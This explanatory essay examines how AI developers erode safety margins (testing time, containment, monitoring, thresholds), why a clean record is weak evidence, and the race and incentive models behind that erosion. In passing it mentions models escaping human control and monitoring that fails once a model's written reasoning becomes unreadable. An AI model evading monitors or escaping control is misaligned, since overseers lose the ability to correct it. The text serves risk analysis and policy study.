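# How AI developers can build up hidden risk by trading safety margins for capability

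## What a safety margin is, and why a clean record can hide risk

In AI development, a safety margin is the distance a developer keeps between what it does and the point where serious harm becomes likely. Developers keep that distance by testing a model before release, limiting what it can reach and watching what it does, all of which can take time, cost money or reduce performance. A developer that does less of this moves faster, and usually nothing bad follows. Meanwhile, tail risk, a small chance of a very large loss, can grow. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) find poor perception of risk behind both the Challenger shuttle disaster of 1986 and the 2008 financial crisis, and they see the same preconditions across the information technology sector. It is hard to settle how far the comparison holds for AI, partly because the most obvious evidence, a record without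 disasters, is much weaker than it looks.

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. California's SB 53, a September 2025 law reproduced in the policy archive AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains, or sets out to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the three examples given in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), each have a safety framework, which is a published policy on which capabilities trigger which safeguards. A system card is a developer's report on one model's capabilities, tests and safeguards.

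Reinforcement learning is training in which a model tries tasks and receives a reward for good results. The model acts during this training, sometimes with software tools, so safeguards matter before release as well as after. The chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts, and people or other programs can read it for signs of trouble.

### The forms a margin takes

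Testing time is the easiest form of safety margin to count. The European Union has a voluntary Code of Practice for developers of the most advanced models. Its signatories accept that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of severe risks (English text in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*). Short tests tend to underestimate what a model can do. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that this can happen when testers allow a model fewer attempts, less computing power or poorer tools than later users will.

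Containment limits what a model can reach, such as networks, accounts and tools, while it is being trained, tested or used inside the company. Monitoring means watching the model's inputs, outputs and actions so that somebody can step in. Readable reasoning helps with monitoring, but only while the written reasoning stays legible and reflects how the model actually reaches its answers. Signatories to the Code must report information that bears on how well their safeguards work, and one listed example is a chain of thought that is harder for humans to read.

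Security protects the model from theft or unauthorised release. The Code sets an unusually concrete benchmark for outside attackers who do not work for a state: about ten experienced professionals with several months, a budget of up to one million euros and no prior access to the company. Staff are also a safety margin, because somebody has to notice an odd result and have time to pursue it, and engineers have to find the software faults that make a model look weaker in a test than it is.

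The last form of safety margin is in the threshold for holding a model back, which a developer can set at the level where it expects severe harm, or lower. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) favours setting it lower, so that developers act when a model brings a "substantial" increase in risk, before it reaches a "severe" one. If the range of uncertainty around a test result overlaps the threshold, the developer should run a larger test before concluding that the model falls below it.

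An engineer can load a steel beam until it breaks, then keep the traffic on a bridge well below that weight. No AI developer knows the equivalent breaking point for its system, so its safety margin must cover that uncertainty as well as ordinary variation in the load. Signatories to the Code have to allow for capability gains after the assessment, tests that measure too little, and safeguards that somebody evades or switches off. It is often unclear how large a developer's margin is. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives partial credit to a framework that defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but faults it for not stating the maximum risk the company will accept. Without that maximum, no one can measure the margin.

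Most of these forms work together as layers, and a developer can thin one layer without seeing any difference. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026), a paper on the safety of space habitats, considers a dangerous fault that starts on average once in ten years. The designers want the yearly chance of harm from it to stay at one in 10,000, so their safeguards can fail at most once in every 1,000 faults. Suppose an AI developer started with those figures and cut back on safeguards until they failed once in 100 faults. The yearly risk would be ten times higher, but the chance of going ten years without harm would fall only from 99.9% to 99%.

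That sum treats the safeguards as a single unit. Splitting them into layers and multiplying the failure rates can make the risk look smaller than it is. Three layers that each fail one time in ten let harm through one time in 1,000, provided that they fail independently. If one fault defeats all three, the figure may be as bad as one in ten. For example, if a model's reasoning becomes unreadable, monitoring that relied on reading it also becomes weaker. Kroll and colleagues describe this as a recurring error in other industries, where organisations multiply small probabilities together, get a tiny result and then ignore it.

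### Hidden risk and unpriced risk

A "hidden" risk may be hidden from outsiders, from the developer's own decision-makers, or from everyone. The distinction matters because the remedies differ.

A risk is hidden from outsiders when the company knows about it and the public does not. Some of this secrecy is lawful and deliberate. Under SB 53, developers with yearly revenue above $500 million must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, but the law exempts those assessments from public-records requests. In Europe, the regulator receives a full report on each model, while the public sees at most a summary from which the developer may remove sensitive material. This secrecy can be justified, since a detailed account of a weakness can help an attacker, but an outsider who reads the summary cannot tell whether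 the safety margin is wide or narrow.

A risk can also stay hidden from the people who decide on a release even after a colleague has written it up. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, use the sociologists' term "structural secrecy" for this. The division of labour and the chain of reporting can be enough to stop a finding from reaching anyone with the authority to act, even if nobody conceals it. The paper's evidence for this at AI companies is indirect. It includes the public departures of safety researchers who said that products had come before safety, but such departures are just as consistent with managers having heard the warnings and disagreed.

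Finally, some risk is hidden from everyone because nobody has the measurements. Ziosi and colleagues explain why this is common at the frontier. There are no relevant historical data on loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down. Many safeguards are too new to have a track record. Incident databases rely largely on voluntary reports and lean towards events that attracted attention. Capability tests, the developers' main instrument, measure what a model can do, but estimating the probability of harm also requires modelling who would use it, how, and against what defences. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) lists experts' estimates of how much AI helps at each stage of a biological attack as a key missing input. It also proposes a threshold for cyber risk, but acknowledges that important quantities remain uncertain.

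A risk is unpriced when its expected cost does not affect the decisions of those who create it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) defines risk as safety engineers do, as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and multiplying the two gives the expected cost. If a release has a 2% chance of causing $1 billion in damage, which is roughly where SB 53 begins to count property damage from a single incident as catastrophic, the expected cost is $20 million. If the company expects to bear a tenth of any loss, it counts only $2 million of that, and the other $18 million is unpriced. If a month of extra testing would remove the risk but cost the company $5 million in delayed sales, the testing would be worthwhile for society, which would avoid $20 million in expected damage, but not for the company, which would avoid only $2 million.

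The risk in that example would remain unpriced even if the company printed the 2% on the first page of its system card. Conversely, a company may tell nobody about a danger but pay in full to reduce it. Disclosure therefore fixes unpriced risk only if someone who reads it, such as a customer, insurer, court or regulator, can change what the developer pays. Kroll and colleagues similarly argue that people knew the hazards behind Chernobyl, Bhopal and other catastrophes beforehand, but social, political and economic conditions kept them from acting.

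### What a clean record can and cannot show

If each release of a new model independently carries the same chance *p* of disaster, the probability that *n* releases pass without one is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Nobody has measured the real value of *p*, but suppose for illustration that it is 2%. A company would then have a 0.98^20, or about 67%, chance of still having a clean record after 20 releases.

A clean record can also be used to estimate an upper limit on the risk. To rule out a 2% risk per release at 95% confidence, a developer needs a run of clean releases long enough that a 2% risk would produce it less than 5% of the time. That takes 149 releases, the smallest *n* for which 0.98^*n* falls below 0.05, or more than twelve years at one major release a month. Statisticians approximate this with the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper limit on the risk at about 3/*n* after *n* trials without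 a failure. For a 2% limit, it gives 150 trials. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) applies the same rule to computers in orbit. Showing that a unit has less than a 1% yearly chance of catastrophic loss takes some 300 unit-years without one, so a one-year pilot of ten units cannot show this.

Industries that allow only a very low rate of catastrophic failure assess safety before they have a long operating record. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* cites aviation guidance that puts the acceptable probability of a catastrophic condition at around one in a billion per flight hour. Engineers show that an aircraft meets this target by analysing its design, testing its parts and using what they know about how those parts fail, rather than by flying it for a billion hours. AI developers could in principle do the same, but they would need well-understood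 components and safeguards with known failure rates, and this is where their evidence is weakest.

All of this assumes that the risk stays the same from one release to the next. There is little reason to expect that with frontier models, because each is meant to do more than the last, and the margins around it may change as well. Suppose instead that the risk starts at 1% and grows by a fifth with each release.

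| Release | Actual risk of this release | Chance of a clean record so far | Constant risk that a clean record would rule out (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 99% | above 95% |
| 5 | 2.1% | 93% | above 45% |
| 10 | 5.2% | 77% | above 26% |
| 17 | 18.5% | 33% | above 16% |
| 20 | 31.9% | 13% | above 14% |

By the tenth release the risk has passed 5%, more than five times its starting level, yet the developer still has about a 77% chance of a clean record. A more careful developer whose risk stayed at 1% throughout would have about a 90% chance, so a clean record does little to distinguish the two. An observer who initially considered the two cases equally likely should, after seeing ten clean releases, assign only a 54% probability to the risk having stayed at 1%.

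Risk that grows this way eventually shows, because most developers would have had a disaster by the twentieth release. Those that had avoided one by luck would wrongly take their clean record as evidence of safety. One developer in three would reach the seventeenth release without a disaster, and the standard calculation would then rule out any risk above 16% when the true figure is 18.5%. The calculation fails because it assumes that every release carries the same risk, when the risk is actually growing.

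There is a serious case for giving service records more weight. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) notes that Airbus A320-series aircraft had by then made over 62 million flights, while flight tests before certification might supply only about a thousand. But the regulator initially needs only enough confidence for a small fleet over, say, six months, not proof for the whole life of the type. If those months pass without failure, they support confidence in a larger fleet for the next six, and so on. An AI developer that gradually widens access to one model can reason in much the same way.

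The argument depends on two things, and a new frontier model weakens both. The first is confidence, based on how engineers built and checked the software, that it probably has no dangerous fault. The second is that the aircraft is the same type in the second six months as in the first. The Code addresses this problem by letting a developer treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one if the developer foresees no materially different way for harm to arise, the new model scores no higher on the relevant capability tests (apart from negligible differences), and the developer knows of no other change likely to raise the risk materially. A model built to outperform its predecessor will ordinarily fail this test because it scores higher. Its developer then has to make a new safety argument. Barkett and colleagues ask for the same thing when they say companies should treat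 past releases as "precedent rather than proof".

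## The case that incentives reward hidden risk

A clean record is weak evidence of safety, but it still brings in customers, investors and bonuses. On the incentive view, this largely explains why safety margins shrink. Whoever takes a shortcut usually gains from it quickly, while any loss may come years later and fall mostly on people who had no say. This can happen without anyone being dishonest. Economists have developed the argument most fully for finance, where the calculations are easiest to follow because some rare events have a market price.

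### How a manager without skill can look skilled

Hedge funds are lightly regulated investment funds, and many report audited gains and losses to investors without revealing how they invested. *The Hedge Fund Game* (Foster and Young, 2007) proves that a manager with no skill can use this secrecy to copy a skilled manager's results.

Suppose the skilled manager beats government bonds by 10% every year. The imitator has a fund of $100 million. He sells 110 million contracts, each of which pays its buyer $1 if the stock market falls below a certain level by a certain date. He picks a level low enough that each contract sells for about nine cents. The sales bring in $10 million, so the fund now holds $110 million, exactly enough to pay every buyer. The market stays above that level at least ten times in eleven, and he then reports a 10% gain. If the market falls below it, the buyers take the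 whole fund. A ten-in-eleven chance of having $110 million is worth $100 million, so at those odds he has added nothing on average.

He can repeat the trick every year, and his chance of lasting ten years is 38.6%. An imitator who aimed for only an extra 5% a year would have a 61% chance. If 100 skilled managers and 100 imitators started together, about 39 of the imitators would still be in business after a decade, with the same record as the skilled managers.

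A typical hedge fund charges 2% of its value each year plus 20% of any gains above a benchmark. Foster and Young calculate that on those terms the skilled manager earns over $80 million in ten years and the imitator can expect over $40 million, even allowing for the chance of a crash. Some imitators sell this kind of insurance to deceive people and others sincerely believe they have outsmarted the market, but their investors face much the same losses.

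The obvious fixes to the pay scheme do not keep him out. If investors hold back his bonus for ten years, he will probably never collect it, but his expected bonus is still about $43 million because the fund will be so large if he does. Requiring him to keep some of his own money in the fund does not change how well off he is relative to the skilled manager.

A penalty heavy enough to deter the imitator also deters the skilled manager, at least if both care only about their average earnings. Suppose each manager must deposit $10 million and forfeit it if the fund crashes. Leaving interest aside, the skilled manager could have turned that money into $25.9 million over the ten years, so he will sign only for a fee above $15.9 million. The imitator has a 61.4% chance of losing the deposit, an average loss of $6.1 million, and a 38.6% chance of collecting the fee, so he too will sign for any fee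 above $15.9 million.

*Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers*, the journal version of the argument, goes further and concludes that no pay scheme based on returns alone can separate skilled managers from unskilled ones. Investors also need to see what a manager holds and why.

An AI developer that skips a month of testing is in a similar position to the imitator. The time and money it saves are its premium for bearing a risk that probably will not materialise before the next release. Unlike the imitator, who produces nothing of value, the developer sells a product that people use. But the developer's position is worse in one respect. The imitator can estimate the odds of a crash from the price of his contracts, but there is no market price for skipped tests, so even a conscientious manager may not know how much risk the company has taken on.

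### Pay, rivals and the crash of 2008

Rajan (2005), then research director of the International Monetary Fund, warned in *The Greenspan Era* that this kind of risk was building up across the financial system, three years before the financial crisis reached its height. He compared modern investment managers with the bankers of the 1950s and 1960s. The bankers earned largely fixed salaries and feared that depositors would withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble, so they were extremely cautious. Modern managers gain a lot from good returns and lose less from bad ones, partly because investors rush into a successful fund and are slower to leave a failing one.

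Managers on such terms have reason to look for risks that do not show up in regular reports. Rajan gives the example of a manager who guarantees other people's debts. Until a debtor defaults, he usually just collects the premiums and seems to earn more than his peers without taking more risk. The full paper, *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?* (2005), includes generous pay in ordinary times in its definition of a tail risk. The usual definition leaves this out, but it explains why anyone would choose to bear such a risk.

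Comparison with rivals adds to the pressure, because a manager who refuses the premium looks worse than his peers in every ordinary year. If he takes the same risk as everyone else, he cannot fall far behind, and if their funds all crash together, he can blame the market and find another job. Rajan thinks investors have too little reason to write stricter contracts, since a fund that attracts new money through good short-term results also spreads its costs over more investors.

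The crisis supports much of this. Acharya, Cooley and colleagues (2010) argue in *Manufacturing Tail Risk* that its fundamental cause was large financial institutions taking on tail risks that threatened the whole system, without enough capital to absorb the losses. The evidence on the people in charge is more mixed. Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010) studied the top five executives at Bear Stearns and at Lehman Brothers, two investment banks that collapsed, in *The Wages of Failure*. Between 2000 and 2008, the Bear Stearns executives took out about $1.4 billion in cash bonuses and share sales, and the Lehman executives about $1 billion. Both sums were far more than the executives' shares had been worth at the start, so they made money overall even though their companies failed.

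However, Fahlenbrach and Stulz, in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, found no evidence that banks did better in the crisis when their chief executives' interests were closer to those of shareholders, and some evidence that they did worse. Chief executives also did not sell their shares in anticipation of the crisis, and they lost a great deal of money.

These findings can be reconciled. An executive can earn enough in the good years to come out ahead even after losing a fortune in the crash. But the chief executives who kept their shares do not seem to have foreseen the crash, which is evidence against the simplest version of the incentive view, in which managers knowingly gamble with other people's money. Their behavior fits better with Foster and Young's sincere imitator, whose pay gives him no reason to doubt his own success. Shareholders can gain from a risk that is bad for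 everyone else, which may help explain why banks whose executives had the "right" incentives performed poorly.

### When the loss is bigger than the company

Shareholders can gain in this way because limited liability means they can lose only what they invested if the company fails. Suppose a shortcut gains a company $1 million but carries a 2% chance of causing a $100 million loss. The expected loss is $2 million, so society is worse off by $1 million on average. But if the company has only $30 million in assets, it cannot lose more than that. Its expected loss is 2% of $30 million, or $0.6 million, so it comes out ahead by $0.4 million on average.

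The company leaves the remaining 1.4 of expected loss out of its calculations, and victims, creditors or taxpayers bear it. Liability rules and compulsory insurance are attempts to make the company count some of that loss.

Richer companies have more to lose, so the company in the example would turn the shortcut down if its assets were above 50. "Assets" here should include the value of future business, which may be most of what a young AI company is worth, so a valuable developer has good reason to avoid ordinary disasters. But that reason doesn't grow with the possible harm once the harm exceeds the company's assets. If the loss were 10,000 instead of 100, society's expected loss would rise from 2 to 200, while the company with assets of 30 would still expect to gain 0.4. Once a loss is large enough to bankrupt the company, it has no financial reason to care how much larger the loss gets.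 This matters for AI because developers' own safety frameworks address mass-casualty attacks and loss of control, which could cause harm far greater than a company's assets.

Even after ten such shortcuts, the company would most likely have a clean record and a gain of 10, but society's expected loss would be nearly 20.

Decision-makers may have even less at stake. If the 2% risk is spread evenly over ten years and a manager leaves after three, only about 0.6 percentage points of it falls before he leaves. His pay will not depend on what happens after that, though he may well still care for reasons of conscience or reputation.

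### Where effort goes, and what better safeguards buy

An employer who wants both speed and safety can still end up rewarding only speed. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom described the general problem in 1991. When a job has several parts and the employer can measure only some of them, strong rewards for the measurable parts draw effort away from the rest. For example, a school that pays teachers by exam results may get better results but less of what exams do not test. Sometimes the employer's best option is to pay a flat salary or give the hard-to-measure work to different people.

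Capability is easier to measure than risk reduction. A team can show that its new model solved more problems than the last one, or that it shipped a product. An engineer who spends a month reducing the chance of a disaster from 2% to 1% will probably have nothing to show for it, because a disaster was unlikely either way. Rewarding staff for passing safety tests helps only up to a point, because they then shift their effort to the dangers that have tests.

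Kroll and colleagues describe the same shift in other industries, where managers come to see safety work as adding cost and delaying improvements. Their example is Boeing, which suppressed many safety activities around a new subsystem in its 737 MAX under business pressure. The company told regulators that the subsystem's good performance in a military tanker was enough evidence of its safety. But the subsystem worked differently in the 737 MAX, Boeing did not tell pilots about key differences, and fatal accidents followed. Boeing had a strong incentive to finish early and also put too much trust in the subsystem's clean record, and it is hard to say how much each contributed.

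Better safeguards do not necessarily solve the problem, because a developer can use the added safety margin to pursue more capability. Economists call this risk compensation. In the best-known example, Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American drivers had responded to safer cars by driving more dangerously. Researchers have disputed the size of the effect ever since.

Suppose an AI company will release any model whose risk of disaster is 2% or less. It has a model with a 4% risk, so it does not release it, and the public faces no risk from it. Then its engineers invent a safeguard that halves the risk. The company releases the model, and the public's risk from it rises from zero to 2%, even though the safeguard worked as intended and the company followed its own rule.

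The safeguard can still be a good idea. The released model may do enough good to justify the risk, and if the developer had planned to release it anyway, the safeguard would halve the danger. Compensation can also stop when taking more risk brings little benefit. Airlines had little to gain from flying more recklessly once aircraft became safe enough for ordinary passengers, so later improvements mostly reduced crashes per flight. It isn't clear that AI developers are near that point, since each increase in capability still opens up valuable new uses. It is unknown how much of each safety improvement they trade for capability. But readers can learn little about a company's safety margin from a report that it has strengthened its safeguards unless the report also covers what the company is now willing to build.

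### The race model

The argument so far applies even to a developer with no rivals. Competition makes the problem worse, because a less cautious company may overtake a more cautious one. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman set out the standard model of this competition in *Racing to the precipice* (2016), and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates it.

Several teams compete to build a transformative AI system. Each has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also its chance of avoiding a disaster, so a level of 0.8 means a 20% chance of disaster. If there is a disaster, every team gets 0. Otherwise the winner gets 1, and each loser gets 1 minus the teams' "enmity", which is how much they mind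 losing to each other. At an enmity of 1, a rival's safe victory is as bad for a team as a disaster.

In one example, two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is 0.4 ahead, and enmity is 0.5, so each team values a safe win by its rival half as much as its own. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.9, the other team could win by dropping its own to just under 0.5. Its payoff would be almost 0.5, compared with 0.45 (half of 0.9) if it let the leader win, so it would cut safety and overtake. The leader can prevent this by lowering its safety level to 0.8. The other team would then need a safety level below 0.4 to win, for a payoff below 0.4, when it could get 0.4 by losing. The leader therefore wins, with a 20% chance of disaster that neither team wanted.

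In general, the leader can afford a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

| Leader's advantage | Enmity | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 90% |

A close race is therefore much more dangerous than a lopsided one, and extra teams make a race closer. If enmity is 1 and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average chance of disaster is 67% with two teams, 75% with three and 83% with five. If capabilities instead range from 0 to 4, differences in ability usually outweigh anything a team could gain by cutting safety, and the average chance of disaster with two teams falls to about 23%.

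These percentages follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. The model has one race and one winner. Unlike real developers, the teams choose their safety levels exactly and know what they are choosing. The model leaves out customers, courts and regulators, and its teams cannot learn from near misses or check that others are keeping an agreement. It also assumes that safety only slows a team down, although an AI system that reliably does what its users want may sell better.

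*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh that relaxes these assumptions. In it, two firms repeatedly decide how fast to advance while sharing a risk of disaster. They can keep racing forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high enough. Firms also find it harder to hold back together when they cannot see each other's capabilities. This seems to conflict with *Racing to the precipice*, where teams take greater risks when they know more about each other's capabilities. The difference seems to depend on whether one firm can respond to another's restraint by holding back too. In a single race, a team mostly uses this information to judge how much safety it must give up to win. Over many rounds, the information can also reassure each firm that the other is still holding back.

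*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the payoffs that would make AI development a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is better for each side whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had raced. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that can match people at most intellectual work.) The paper argues that people who see AI this way overestimate the prize, underestimate the dangers to the racer, and forget that racing encourages the other side to race. If so, holding back may be in a developer's own interest. The argument is strongest for disasters that would harm the developer along with everyone else. But it can only change the decisions of people who accept its estimate of the danger, and they may not accept it if the risk is hidden from them.

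Some experimental evidence also suggests that people race even when they would bear the risk themselves. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. The unsafe choice brought faster progress and more money immediately, but added to a risk borne only by the person who made it. The researchers set the maximum risk at 10%, 60% or 90% and kept the competition the same. They conclude that unsafe choices could arise from early habits, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind, as well as from a taste for risk. Limited liability cannot explain this result, because participants bore the risk of their own choices. However, volunteers in a stylised game differ greatly from the board of an AI company, since they have much less money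 at stake and no colleagues to object.

### Rivalry in written policy

Developers have put some of this reasoning into their safety frameworks through the idea of marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to some baseline, such as a world without AI or the models available in 2023. Measuring marginal risk is often sensible because a model's total risk is so hard to estimate. It becomes a problem when the baseline is whatever a company's competitors have released.

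In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks refer to marginal risk in this sense, explicitly or by implication: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Amazon's framework only compares its models with "other publicly available research or existing tools", which might include rival models, while OpenAI and Anthropic had clauses that spelled out when they might lower their safeguards.

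OpenAI added its clause in April 2025. It lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable ones. To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce it publicly. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's and share information to support that claim.

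Anthropic's policy loosened over a longer period. In 2023 it allowed weaker restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. Under the policy from October 2024, Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. The company reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. It promised to acknowledge the overall risk and to press the US government for regulation. The May 2025 version kept the clause.

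These clauses have some merit. If a dangerous capability is already freely available, a company that spends heavily on securing its own version may lose business without making anyone safer. Williams and colleagues accept that this sounds reasonable, but point out that the company would have to establish three difficult things.

The company would first need to know that the rival's model is as capable as it seems. Developers struggle to establish this even for their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter protections, it said that it had not yet determined whether the model had definitely passed the threshold that required them. The company would then need to know that the rival's safeguards are weaker, but some of them may be confidential or invisible from outside, so it could easily conclude that they don't exist.

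Finally, it would need to show that lowering its own safeguards would add little to the total risk. This is most plausible for deliberate misuse, because someone who wants to do harm could use the rival's model instead. Even then, the argument holds only if that person knows the rival's model is more useful, can switch to it easily, and gains nothing from using both. The argument is much weaker for accidents, because harm from bad medical advice, for example, grows with the number of people who receive it. It is weakest for loss of control. If one model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, adding a second with the same independent chance raises the chance that at least one escapes to almost 2%, and six such models would raise it to 5.9%.

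Williams and colleagues also worry about a "boiling frog" effect, in which each company accepts an increase in risk that looks small, and the total rises unnoticed. Suppose six companies take turns revising their safeguards, and each allows itself 10% more risk than the current industry level. After one round, the level has risen by 77%. After two, it is more than three times the original level.

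OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer partly answers this. If every company kept such a promise, standards could still fall towards those of the least careful developer, but not below them. How well a company can keep the promise also depends on how much it knows about its rival's safeguards. European transport regulation uses a comparative rule too, but it requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the best existing ones.

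Anthropic made a larger change on 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, took effect without the company's earlier pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported the change as a move to avoid slowing development and wrote that Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

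The reasoning is close to that of the marginal-risk clauses. A company that stops while its rivals are level with it gives up its position, and the world may be no safer, particularly if it was one of the more careful companies. Withdrawing a promise the company no longer expects to keep also has some value, since outsiders might otherwise have relied on it. But in the race model, the danger is greatest when the leader has only a small advantage, because that leader is under the most pressure to cut safety. A promise to pause that depends on having a large lead gives the least protection in that situation.

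### Whether reputation is enough

A defender of the companies can argue that they already have commercial reasons to be careful. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a company with a reputation for safety may earn a "trust premium" by attracting customers, business partners and talented staff, and may gain more influence over future regulation. A disaster would also cost a developer far more than its legal bill, because customers could leave suddenly.

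*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) describes a variant of the race model that includes the risk to a team's reputation. Two teams share a market in proportion to their speed, but if a team is found to have ignored safety, nobody adopts its product and it earns nothing. Suppose that cutting corners doubles a team's speed. Against a careful rival, its market share would rise from a half to two thirds if it isn't found out. Leaving out the cost of precautions and any prize for finishing first, cutting corners raises its expected earnings only if the chance of being found out is below 25%.

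The commercial incentive to fix a fault then depends on how likely customers are to notice it. They will quickly notice a chatbot that insults people or a coding tool that deletes files, so developers have strong commercial reasons to fix such faults. But a thin safety margin against a rare disaster produces no complaints, and it may make the product faster and cheaper. The people who would suffer in a disaster may not be customers at all.

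Reputation also tends to follow the track record. Foster and Young's imitator has an excellent record until the crash, so until then he attracts new investors at the same rate as the skilled manager. In the same way, a lucky developer can earn the same trust premium as a careful one while spending less. Several developers paused training or delayed releases in 2026, so commercial pressure can evidently be resisted, but some of the best-known pauses came after incidents had already exposed a problem. Reputation could protect a wide safety margin before anything goes wrong only if customers could see how wide it was, and at present they mostly see just the product.

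## The case that organisations drift towards failure without deciding to

A company's clean record can mislead its own staff as well as its customers. On the drift view, the typical case is Foster and Young's sincere imitator, who mistakes luck for skill. Competent, well-meaning staff accept slightly more risk than before, for reasons that look sound at the time. When nothing goes wrong, they take the new level as the starting point for their next decision, so the total risk can grow large without anyone having chosen it.

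The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed this account in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing all seven astronauts. She called the process the normalisation of deviance, in which people come to see a breach of a safety norm as normal because no disaster has followed.

### The O-rings

The shuttle's booster rockets came in segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings at each joint kept burning gas from escaping. The design assumed that hot gas would not damage the rings. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one of them. Engineers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, investigated and judged the damage acceptable because the ring had still sealed the joint and there was a second ring behind it. When erosion turned up again, they had already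 studied and approved that kind of damage.

Vaughan found that the same cycle repeated over the following years. A sign of danger appeared, officials formally acknowledged it, engineers reviewed the evidence, officials formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. Everyone followed the procedures. In 1985, after worse damage, NASA formally barred launches because of the joint, then waived the bar for each flight.

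Gas had eroded a ring to a depth of a third of its radius, and tests suggested that a ring would fail only when the damage was a full radius deep, so officials spoke of a "safety factor of three". Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, objected that if a bridge beam cracks a third of the way through under an ordinary load, the bridge has no safety factor, because its designers never meant the beam to crack. He also found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly one in 100 per flight, while managers put it at one in 100,000. The shuttle had made 24 flights without a loss, which was only enough to rule out a risk above about 12% per flight.

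On the eve of the launch, with freezing weather forecast, Thiokol's engineers urged NASA to wait. Vice recounts that Larry Mulloy, a NASA manager, replied, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch — next April?" Thiokol's managers then withdrew the objection, although Allan McDonald, one of the company's engineers, refused to sign the approval. Barkett and colleagues see this as a reversal of the burden of proof, because engineers who had once needed to show that a flight was safe now had to show that it was unsafe.

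They struggled to do so partly because they had also seen damage after a warm launch, which made the link with cold look doubtful. The investigating commission later made a simple comparison that the people on the call had not, between the damaged flights and the undamaged ones. All four launches with the joint at 17°C or below had ring damage, compared with three of the 20 warmer ones. NASA and Thiokol already had those records. This is strong evidence for Vaughan's reading, because people knowingly gambling would have had little reason to argue about the data, and people hiding a danger would not have kept such thorough files on it.

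### Work that migrates towards the edge

The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen gave a more general account in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). He pictured everyday working practice as a point moving inside a space with three boundaries. If practice crosses the first, the organisation goes bankrupt; if it crosses the second, staff have more work than they can manage; and if it crosses the third, accidents happen. Managers keep pushing practice away from bankruptcy, and staff look for easier ways to get through the day. Both pressures tend to move practice towards the accident boundary.

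An organisation can reach that boundary without anyone aiming for it. People constantly try small variations in how they work, and the ones that save money or effort tend to stick. They can tell from budgets and tired colleagues when they are close to the first two boundaries, but they may learn where the safety boundary was only after crossing it. Safety campaigns push the other way, but the pressure on cost and workload continues after they end. Backup systems can make matters worse, because several people may each weaken one layer of protection while relying on layers that their colleagues are weakening too.

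Small cuts to testing time add up quickly. Suppose an AI developer starts with the 20 business days of testing that Europe's Code of Practice treats as appropriate, and each new release gets 5% less than the one before. The first cut is a single day and later cuts are smaller, but about 12 days remain after ten cuts and about seven after 20. A manager who compares each plan only with the previous one never sees a large change, whereas comparing it with the original 20 days would reveal the drift.

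### Four mechanisms, and how well they fit AI

Barkett and colleagues draw four mechanisms from research on organisational failure: production pressure, false assurance from past success, structural secrecy and the erosion of independent oversight. They argue that AI developers now show all four together.

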